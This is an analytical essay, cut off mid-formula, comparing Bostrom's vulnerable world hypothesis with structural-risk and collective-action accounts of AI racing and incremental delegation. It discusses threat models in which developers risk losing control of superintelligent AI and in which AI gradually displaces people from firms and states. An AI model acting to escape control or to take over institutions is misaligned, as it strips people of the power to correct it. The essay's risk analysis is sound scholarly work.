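# What the vulnerable world hypothesis adds to structural-risk and collective-action accounts of AI

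## AI racing, delegation and three ways of describing them

Frontier racing is competition that pushes developers of the most capable AI systems to move faster or take more risks than they would if they coordinated. Incremental delegation is the transfer of work and decisions from people to AI systems in steps that each appeal to whoever takes them. Both can happen without anyone intending harm or any system malfunctioning. A firm that releases a model early to keep its customers and an engineer who lets a model write the next piece of code are both acting sensibly given their own situations. The concern is the combined effect of many such choices.

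People describe that worry in three ways. One comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns technologies that devastate civilization by default. Another, structural risk, comes from writing on AI policy. The oldest, the collective action problem, comes from economics. All three fit racing and delegation at least loosely, which raises the question of whether Bostrom's description adds anything to the other two.

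### The two cases

The leading developers are close together. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On this chess-style scale, the 22-point gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth means that voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53 times in 100. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" in September (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He has an interest in how the public sees the race, since his company leads it and is about to sell shares.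 But Karpf (2026), a hostile critic, also sees a race, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* describes a handful of companies "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Neither of them measures how much slower or safer the same firms would be if they coordinated, and the definition of racing depends on that comparison.

Delegation is easier to count. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September the company added that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Its account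 is most useful for showing how one step of delegation leads to the next. Once a model writes code faster than people can read it, human review becomes the bottleneck, which creates a reason to delegate some of the reviewing too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Outside the AI companies the shares are lower. Fortune (2026) cited a January study which estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

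The two cases reinforce each other. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent about eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. People still control the work, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR on "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". A developer that delegates more to AI can therefore move faster, and a rival that holds back risks falling behind. Competition also affects what gets reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)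 notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Many more people can take part in delegation than in racing, because only a handful of companies can race at the frontier, while anyone with a computer can delegate tasks to AI.

### Externalities, public goods and two kinds of game

In a collective action problem, each actor does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. For example, when the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon everyone has the same view as before but is less comfortable. No one can fix this by sitting down alone, because the people in front would still block their view.

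An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a person has no private reason to consider when acting. Someone who lights a wood stove pays for the wood but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. Externalities can also be good, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a nearby orchard. Delegating work to AI already has small externalities. An employee quoted by Anthropic finds that asking Claude is faster than asking a colleague and doesn't mean owing anyone a favour, but calls each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration". The person asking saves time, but the rest of the team loses some of the contact that held it together.

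Some externalities are not collective action problems. If a factory pollutes a river and only the villages downstream suffer, the owner gains nothing from coordinating with anyone unless someone pays him. Drivers in a traffic jam do face a collective action problem, since each of them both adds to the delay and suffers from it. AI racing may involve both kinds of externality, because a careless developer endangers bystanders who have no part in the race, and a large enough accident would also endanger the developer and its rivals.

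A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, and that isn't used up when one person enjoys it. Street lighting is the usual example. Suppose ten households live on an unlit lane, and every pound spent on lighting is worth 20p to each of them. The lane gets £2 of benefit for each pound, but the household that paid gets back only 20p. If all ten pay £100, each receives light worth £200 and comes out £100 ahead. A household that keeps its money while the other nine pay comes out £180 ahead, and one that pays alone loses £80. So each household is £80 better off keeping its money, whether or not the others pay.

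Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each member does better by defecting, whatever the others do, yet everyone would rather all cooperate than all defect. If every pound spent gives each of *n* members a benefit of *b* pounds, the dilemma arises when *b* is less than 1 and *n* × *b* is more than 1. In the lane example, *b* is 0.2 and *n* × *b* is 2.

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* centres on the temptation to free ride, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarizes Olson as arguing that each member's share of the good shrinks as the group grows, so small groups organize more easily and large ones need some form of compulsion. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, objected that people often cooperate more than this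 account predicts, because they deal with each other repeatedly, talk, and favour those who reciprocate.

The contractor might instead put up the lights only if all ten households pay £100, with no refunds. The lights are still worth £200 to each household, so one that expects the other nine to pay does best to pay as well. One that expects even a single neighbour to hold back does best to hold back too, since it would lose its £100 and get no lights. This is a coordination game, in which each household cooperates if the rest do.

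| One household's gain or loss | Prisoner's dilemma (every pound buys some light) | Coordination game (lights only if all ten pay) |
|---|---|---|
| It pays, and so do the other nine | +£100 | +£100 |
| It keeps its money, the other nine pay | +£180 | £0 |
| It pays, and nobody else does | −£80 | −£100 |
| Nobody pays | £0 | £0 |

The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game, households need assurance that the others will pay, and a meeting where everyone sees everyone else sign may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same meeting achieves little by itself, because a household that is certain its neighbours will pay still gains by keeping its own money. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a levy, a fine, or the prospect of needing the neighbours' help next year. For AI developers, the corresponding question is whether a company that could verify its rivals'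 restraint would slow down or use the chance to pull ahead. An observer who sees every firm racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are playing, because "nobody pays", the equivalent of every firm racing, is a stable outcome in both columns of the table.

### Three descriptions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines a Type-2b vulnerability as a level of technology at which a great many actors have incentives to take slightly damaging actions whose combined effect is civilizational devastation. The definition assumes what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance, and many actors with diverse, recognizably human motives.

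Structural risk arises from the environment actors operate in and the incentives they face, and changing one actor's behaviour would leave it about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because discussions of misuse and accidents tend to focus on the last person or system in a long chain of causes.

The economist describes racing and delegation as collective action problems like the unlit lane, with safety or sound judgement in place of the lighting. Hila models delegation as a prisoner's dilemma in which relying on AI suits each user but, without safeguards, weakens the standards of knowledge that all users share.

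The three descriptions overlap a good deal. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition includes the lack of a reliable way to solve global coordination problems, which is close to saying that collective action problems go unsolved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology opens "new trade-offs between private gain and public harm", which an economist would call an externality, and they conclude that structural risks require collective action. Someone who already knew the economist's description might suspect that the other two only rename it.

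### Four tests of addition

A doctor who tells a patient with a sore throat that he has pharyngitis has only given him the medical term for a sore throat. He learns much more if she says he has strep throat. That diagnosis distinguishes his illness from the many sore throats caused by viruses and identifies the bacterium causing his pain. It also gives the doctor a basis for predicting complications, since untreated strep sometimes leads to rheumatic fever, and for prescribing antibiotics, which would be useless against a virus.

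A description of AI racing or delegation can add to another description in the same four ways:

1. It could sort cases differently, so that two situations which one description puts together fall apart under the other, or the reverse.
2. It could predict something different, for instance that catastrophe is the likely result where the other description implies only waste or a moderate loss.
3. It could name a mechanism that the other misses, some step in how ordinary choices turn into disaster.
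4. It could change which policy is best, how much of it is best, or when to adopt it.

A description relabels a known account if it restates that account in new words without changing what it implies about classification, prediction, explanation or policy.

Facts about AI do not favour any one of the three descriptions, because all three can accommodate them. An economist with a payoff table can use the fact that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code as readily as Bostrom can. The tests should also compare the hypothesis with the strongest versions of its rivals. Showing that Type-2b goes beyond a textbook example about street lamps would prove little if an economist could get the same result by writing a larger loss into the table. The answer may also differ between the two rivals, since an idea can be new to the economics of collective action but already familiar to writers on structural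 risk.

Bostrom makes a modest claim for the vulnerable world hypothesis. He regards its truth as an open question and says his chief contribution is that the hypothesis and its related concepts help to "surface important considerations and possibilities". Concepts can be useful in this way even to someone who already knows the considerations. But unless they change how someone sorts, predicts, explains or chooses, they add only emphasis. The sections that follow apply these four tests to racing and delegation, starting from what the hypothesis claims.

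## What the vulnerable world hypothesis claims

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put a ball back. People have drawn a great many white balls, which are beneficial technologies. Grey balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

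Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to produce. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that learned this first could ban nuclear physics and confiscate batteries and glass, but students would wonder about the ban, some would work out the reason, and people would hide some of the materials. Before long, extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would start destroying cities.

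### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely" unless the world moves far enough away from the semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis could be true even if no catastrophe ever happens, because the world might change enough to keep a vulnerability from causing one. Bostrom calls such a change stabilization.

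One commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the paper, worried that the urn metaphor would lead readers to think devastation is inevitable as long as anyone keeps drawing, which Bostrom does not claim. The commenter suggested an urn in which some white balls lighten the balls that remain, as a century of medical advances has lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic.

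"Technology" here includes scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. A new way of running a company could in principle be a black ball, so the habit of handing decisions to AI systems could be one too, just as the systems themselves could.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. The first is limited preventive policing, which means that states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The second is limited global governance, which matters most when states' vital security interests are at stake, because states then find it hardest to coordinate. The third is diverse motives. Many people care a good deal about money,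 power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The word "semi-anarchic" covers states' incomplete control over individuals as well as the lack of a world government. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, which Bostrom counts as a degree of anarchy. Societies survive these failures because one murderer can usually kill only a few people.

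Civilizational devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold also far exceeds any fall on record. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and the world economy regained most of that within a few years.

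Bostrom sets the threshold for harm below human extinction, though he mentions a version of the hypothesis that uses extinction. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Someone who distrusts government surveillance might still accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

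### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is the easy nuclear bomb. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably not survive.

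In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause civilizational devastation and have incentives to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have suffered relatively little damage. Each side might then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to, even if neither wanted a war.

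A Type-2b vulnerability comes from a great many small harms rather than one large one. The example is "worse global warming", a version of climate change much more severe than the real one.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that people set off by accident. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter, though physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely. Bostrom reserves this type for cases of bad luck, in which the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

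Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities depend on ordinary motives. Only a very unusual person would blow up a city knowing he would suffer greatly for it, but a wide range of people would strike first to avoid annihilation, or drive to work despite the emissions.

### The Type-2b definition, clause by clause

When Bostrom wrote, typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5 degrees of warming by 2100 if nobody acted to cut emissions. In his "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and the same emissions bring 15 or 20 degrees. He adds that things would be worse still if fossil fuels were cheaper and more abundant, if clean energy were more expensive, or if the gases built up for years without much visible effect before temperatures rose sharply. It may also be necessary to suppose that no one can cool the planet artificially. He needs these assumptions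 because he does not think that actual warming, though serious, clearly threatens civilization on this scale.

The definition begins with "some level of technology", so a vulnerability of this kind belongs to a whole state of technical development and need not come from a single machine. In the climate example, cars, power stations and cheap drilling all contribute. The definition also assumes the semi-anarchic default condition, so the same technology could be harmless in a world that could enforce a limit on emissions everywhere.

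The next condition is that there are "a great many actors", whom Bostrom also describes as "individually insignificant". He gives no minimum number. *How vulnerable is the world?*, his later essay with van der Merwe, gives "electricity users, drivers" as examples. These actors must face incentives with wide appeal, such as money, status and convenience. Global warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive chose to.

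Each action in a Type-2b vulnerability must be only slightly damaging, so Bostrom thinks one actor's decision to be more careful would do "basically nothing" about the vulnerability. A driver who stays at home, for example, makes almost no difference to the climate, whereas a president who decides against a nuclear first strike may save civilization.

Finally, the combined effect has to be civilizational devastation. This requirement excludes nearly all familiar cases of many people each doing a little harm, such as traffic jams and overfishing in one bay. Bostrom leaves open how the small harms combine. They might add up, or do little until they pass a threshold and then cause great damage at once.

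### Runaway mob

Burning fuel suits a driver whether or not other people drive, which makes emissions a prisoner's dilemma like the unlit lane. Bostrom's "runaway mob", another Type-2b example, works differently. The mob kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, and it becomes more formidable as it grows.

Nobody has a reason to start killing neighbours if there is no mob, but once the mob is large, refusing to join is likely to be fatal. A person's best choice depends on what everyone else does, so "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are both stable. This is a coordination game, like the contractor's offer to light the lane only if all ten households paid, except that the mob punishes people for staying out. Bostrom describes the mob as a bad social equilibrium that can be hard to reform once it is established, though he doesn't use the terms of game theory here.

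The mob example fits one clause of the definition poorly, because killing someone is a slight harm only when compared with the devastation of a civilization. Still, the example shows that Type-2b covers more than prisoner's dilemmas. The definition requires that people have incentives to do damage, but it doesn't specify whether those incentives would remain if everyone else stopped.

Bostrom suggests that such a mob would be more likely if an invention let criminal enterprises grow much larger. The invention might be a scheme of payments and penalties that runs on cryptographic software. It would not need to be destructive in itself.

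### How much altruism would help

Bostrom gives a numerical argument that improving people's motives would rarely be enough, even if ordinary motives cause the trouble.

Bostrom imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income. If half the world's population takes the action, civilization is devastated. Few people have any reason to take it when *X* is zero, but more do so as *X* rises. Bostrom thinks the value that would tempt half the population is "perhaps less than 1 per cent". For someone who earns £30,000 a year, 1 per cent is £300.

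This view of people is less cynical than it may sound. Anyone who takes the action is certain to get the £300, and their choice is very unlikely to decide whether the total reaches half. Someone who cared only about himself would take the action for a penny. The 1 per cent is a rough measure of how much most people would give up to avoid contributing to a disaster they could not prevent alone.

Now suppose that people become twice as altruistic, so that it takes 2 per cent of income to tempt half of them. This averts disaster only if the action saves people between 1 and 2 per cent of their income. If it saves them 0.5 per cent, too few would have taken it to cause disaster anyway, and if it saves them 5 per cent, more than half still take it.

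How much protection that gives depends on the size of the gains from dangerous technologies, which Bostrom does not estimate. If gains were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 per cent of income, a gain of 1 to 10 per cent would be as likely as one of 10 to 100 per cent. Doubling altruism would then prevent about 15 per cent of the disasters, and preventing half would take a tenfold increase. If most gains were instead just above 1 per cent, doubling altruism would prevent most of the disasters.

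The figure of 1 per cent is also a guess. Bostrom supports it by pointing out how little most people give to global charity, but he concedes that they might sacrifice much more to avoid causing harm than to do good. If the correct figure were 10 per cent, fewer technologies would be dangerous, and doubling altruism would prevent about 30 per cent of the remaining disasters, on the same assumption about gains. The argument also covers only the direct effect of kinder choices. Bostrom allows that slightly more benevolent people might also be more willing to support the institutions that could stop everyone at once.

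Bostrom is more hopeful about changing motives in Type-2a cases, where only a few actors matter. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### The hypothesis and the typology

The vulnerable world hypothesis is distinct from the typology of vulnerabilities, though people often confuse the two. The hypothesis is a claim about where technological development leads, and it could be false. Bostrom does not say whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and Bostrom and van der Merwe agree. The typology is a set of terms for describing ways the world might be vulnerable. One can use it without accepting the hypothesis, and Bostrom's own main examples of these vulnerabilities are scenarios that never happened.

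Someone who rejects the hypothesis can therefore still ask whether AI racing has the form of a Type-2a or a Type-2b vulnerability. The hypothesis could also be true for reasons unrelated to AI, since an easily made virus would be enough to make it true.

Using the Type-2b label in earnest while staying neutral about the hypothesis is harder, because the label includes devastation. Delegation might involve many actors, broad incentives and slight harms, and still lead to a mediocre world, not a devastated one. It would then have the form of a Type-2b vulnerability without being one. Anyone who calls delegation a Type-2b vulnerability is claiming that it leads to devastation unless the world changes. If that claim is right, the urn contains a black ball and the hypothesis is true.

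### Where Bostrom puts the race to superintelligence

Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Type-2a. This appears in the paper's note 29, which accompanies a story about the first atomic bomb.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this three years later. Bostrom imagines instead that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American project would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

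If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it. The cause would have been partly bad luck and partly rivalry, which gave the Americans a reason to take a chance they would otherwise have refused. Bostrom therefore classes the case as Type-2a. The harm here is a risk that a few powerful actors impose on everyone else.

In the AI version, given in note 29, competition could leave a leading developer having to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar choice for governments, presumably the United States and China, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Companies can be powerful actors too, and *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum post that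 summarizes Bostrom's typology, suggests Google and Facebook as examples.

Counting imposed risk as harm includes cases that fall well short of the hypothesis. A single gamble with a 1 per cent chance of disaster is far from making devastation "extremely likely". It would take about 230 independent gambles of that size, or 22 with a 10 per cent risk each, for the chance of at least one disaster to reach 90 per cent. A race can therefore fit Bostrom's account of Type-2a without showing that the world is vulnerable in the hypothesis's sense, unless the risks are large or developers take them repeatedly.

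Reading the AI race as Type-2b replaces the decisive launch with many smaller acts, such as cutting a week from testing, bringing a release forward or making another investment in the company that seems to be ahead. This could be a fair description if the main harm comes from a slow decline in standards, but it fits badly if the danger is that one developer will launch a system nobody can control, which is the case Bostrom had in mind.

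A larger number of developers would not be enough to turn the race into a Type-2b vulnerability, in which each act does only slight damage. *AGI in a vulnerable world* considers a future in which many people could build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most intellectual work) and unsafe versions are much easier to build than safe ones. If any one of those unsafe versions could devastate civilization, each of the many developers would be as dangerous as the few actors in a Type-2a case.

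### Why delegation is the closer match

A race between a few AI developers resembles the problem of nuclear weapons. Delegation by millions of users and firms resembles climate change, in which each contribution is trivial but the total may be significant. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrast between a technology in the hands of "a handful of powerful actors" and "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world".

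*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) groups two actions under the heading of an AI race, in which competition compels actors "to deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to AIs". Bostrom's typology separates them, because only a few actors can deploy a very dangerous system, while a small business can cede a little control by letting a model choose its suppliers.

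Delegation meets most of the Type-2b definition. There are many actors, and their incentives are ordinary, such as saving time and money. Even small incentives can matter. One hour saved in a forty-hour week is 2.5 per cent of a person's working time. If that time is worth its usual pay, then on Bostrom's figures doubling people's altruism would not outweigh the gain. Each act of delegation usually does very little harm, if any.

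Kasirzadeh's account of gradual catastrophe is broader than this. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include cyberattacks and bioterrorism as well as job losses and mass surveillance, so the contributors need not be ordinary people responding to widely shared incentives. Type-2b covers only the part of this process in which the damage comes from normal choices that each look harmless.

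The last clause is the difficult one for delegation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* treats this as potentially an existential catastrophe but reports disagreement about how serious the problem is. Such a loss of influence might not count as devastation as Bostrom defines it, which requires a "destructive event" at least as bad as the losses he lists. People could lose control of their institutions while nobody died and world GDP kept rising. The stricter version of his hypothesis fits better in this respect because it concerns existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent blighting of humanity's future as well as extinction.

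## Structural risk and incremental delegation to AI

Structural risk, unlike Bostrom's vulnerabilities, has no minimum severity. It can be any harm, from a car crash to a nuclear war, that is caused by the situation people are in, so it can include a slow loss of influence over governments and markets.

### What accidents and misuse leave out

In 2019, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, someone uses a working system for a bad purpose, such as faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division led policymakers towards a narrow set of remedies, all dealing with the last step before the harm: ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

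Their example of a structural cause is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government that feared an attack had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

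AI could change the situation people face in a similar way. If it helped states find one another's hidden missiles, a government might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing its own, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. This is close to Bostrom's "safe first strike". Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention that AI might favour large companies over small ones, or make personal data so profitable that privacy disappears.

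The situation in which an AI system is developed can also affect the system. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

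### The one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that one agent could often behave differently and the risk "would basically be left unchanged". They therefore doubt an assumption common in thinking about misuse and accidents, that stopping a malicious person or making an engineer more careful would make a large difference. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

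Suppose twenty skiers cross an unstable slope, and each has a 5 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one starts an avalanche is 64 per cent. If one skier stays at home, it falls to 62 per cent, which is basically unchanged. With only two skiers, one staying at home would cut the risk from almost 10 per cent to 5. The result of the test is therefore a matter of degree, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not say how small the change in risk has to be.

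One agent's restraint can also fail to reduce a risk because someone else takes that agent's place. If there is a queue for the ski lift, another skier fills the empty place and the risk stays at 64 per cent. This can happen even when there are only a few agents and each is dangerous. One driver's restraint barely matters because his emissions are tiny, whereas a large company that refuses to automate may achieve little because a competitor takes its customers. The one-agent test does not distinguish between these cases, but Bostrom's Type-2b definition covers only cases like the driver's, because it requires each action to do slight damage.

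The Uber crash seems to fail the test, because the pedestrian would probably have lived if the engineers had left automatic braking on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe can reply that their test concerns the level of risk, not one particular death. Other engineers under the same pressure might have made the same choice, or compromised safety in some other way the following month. This reply is plausible, but it depends on what other people would have done, which investigating a single crash can't establish.

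### A perspective or a category

Six years later, Google DeepMind adopted a version of the test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which divides severe risks from advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment here means that a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems and could not have been averted "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

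Dafoe is a co-author, but the new wording is narrower than his 2019 test. That test concerns the level of risk, while the new wording concerns whether a change would have prevented the harm. An emergency brake is a safety control on one system, so the Uber crash no longer qualifies as a structural risk.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the scope of their plan. They regard these risks as a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach, and they point out that many of the remedies require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily supply. They do expect some of their technical work to help regulators. This division of labour is sensible for a technical paper, but it is based on who is able to act, so it does not imply that structural risks are smaller or less likely than the others.

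Other writers have used the term "structural risk" more loosely. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as three kinds of risk that organizations have to manage. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) recommends a structural approach to effects that nobody can trace to individual actions, and describes the AI race itself as a systemic risk that arises when AI interacts with global politics and a poorly governed market. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) applies the idea to people's habit of turning to AI for hard judgement calls. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) draws on research into complex systems to study how the rapid spread of AI could produce "emergent, system-level dynamics".

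The term "structural risk" may cover so much that it is too vague to be useful. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, report that they kept getting confused about where the category ended. If competition leads a developer to skimp on safety and an accident results, for example, that accident has a structural cause. If nearly every risk has some structural cause, it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural.

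They answer by treating structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would. They allow that some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence. Their examples include stories in which capable, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot stay competitive otherwise.

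One of the two later became more sceptical, writing in the comments below the post that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. The same person thought it unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of these. On this view, people should keep incentives in mind but may not need a special term for them.

The term "structural risk" can also affect whom people blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unforeseeable. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, commented that "structural" suggests even more strongly that nobody was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural risk" was often the better description. He worried that people would otherwise just expect developers to be more careful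 and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Both concerns can be right, as with the Uber engineers, who were under pressure and also made a reckless decision.

Calling structural risk a perspective answers the complaint that its boundaries are vague, but a perspective can't be false and predicts very little by itself. To learn how likely a disaster is, or why it would happen, one needs a theory about a particular structure.

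### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues offer such a theory about delegation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by observing that governments and markets serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend on what firms produce. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think people generally underestimate how much this need protects them, because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

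States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on guards who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

The next step is for AI to replace this labour and judgement. A firm can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that insist on close human supervision may lose business to firms that don't. Governments may automate for fear of falling behind others. People also have less reason to learn a skill they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to use AI.

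Delegation of this kind easily passes the one-agent test. Most individual decisions to delegate are too small to matter, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that delegate to displace those that hold out. The risk does not depend on any AI system seeking power or making a sudden leap in ability.

As institutions need people less, people become less able to correct them. A strike works because the employer loses the strikers' output, so it achieves little if machines do the work. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can be less responsive to its citizens, as some oil-rich states are. With automated surveillance and policing, it could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

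Using one institution to repair another can leave people dependent on the second. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for example, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the arrangement relies on the state remaining responsive. They also expect direct limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Firms gain more by evading the rules when the forbidden uses are more valuable, and countries that enforce the limits may fall behind those that do not.

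The most doubtful step in this argument is the inference that people who are no longer needed will become powerless. Most pensioners no longer work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway's government receives a great deal of oil money and remains democratic. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections matter only as long as officials, judges and soldiers uphold the results, and that AI would replace those people too. Norway also still needs its workers and taxpayers. Still, the examples suggest that people can lose their economic value without quickly losing political influence, and that much depends on who staffs the state.

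The theory rests on historical analogies and reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely each step is, but they propose ways to tell whether the process is under way, such as measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws.

### A model of delegating and checking

Hila's purely theoretical paper examines a smaller part of the problem, the choice between checking an AI system's output and simply accepting it. He describes five ways of using AI, ranging from treating its answers as prompts for one's own reasoning to accepting them with little or no scrutiny. People move between these habits depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice, and how much effort checking takes.

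Some of Hila's users learn to delegate only where it is safe. Others care mainly about how much they produce, and come to accept nearly everything because the AI's answers are fluent and usually good enough. Hila assumes that fluency can hide errors and that AI companies have an incentive to make their systems seem trustworthy, whether or not they are.

He then considers what happens when many people delegate. The benefit to one person of delegating, *U*, depends on *n*, the number of people who do it:

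*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *r* × *n*

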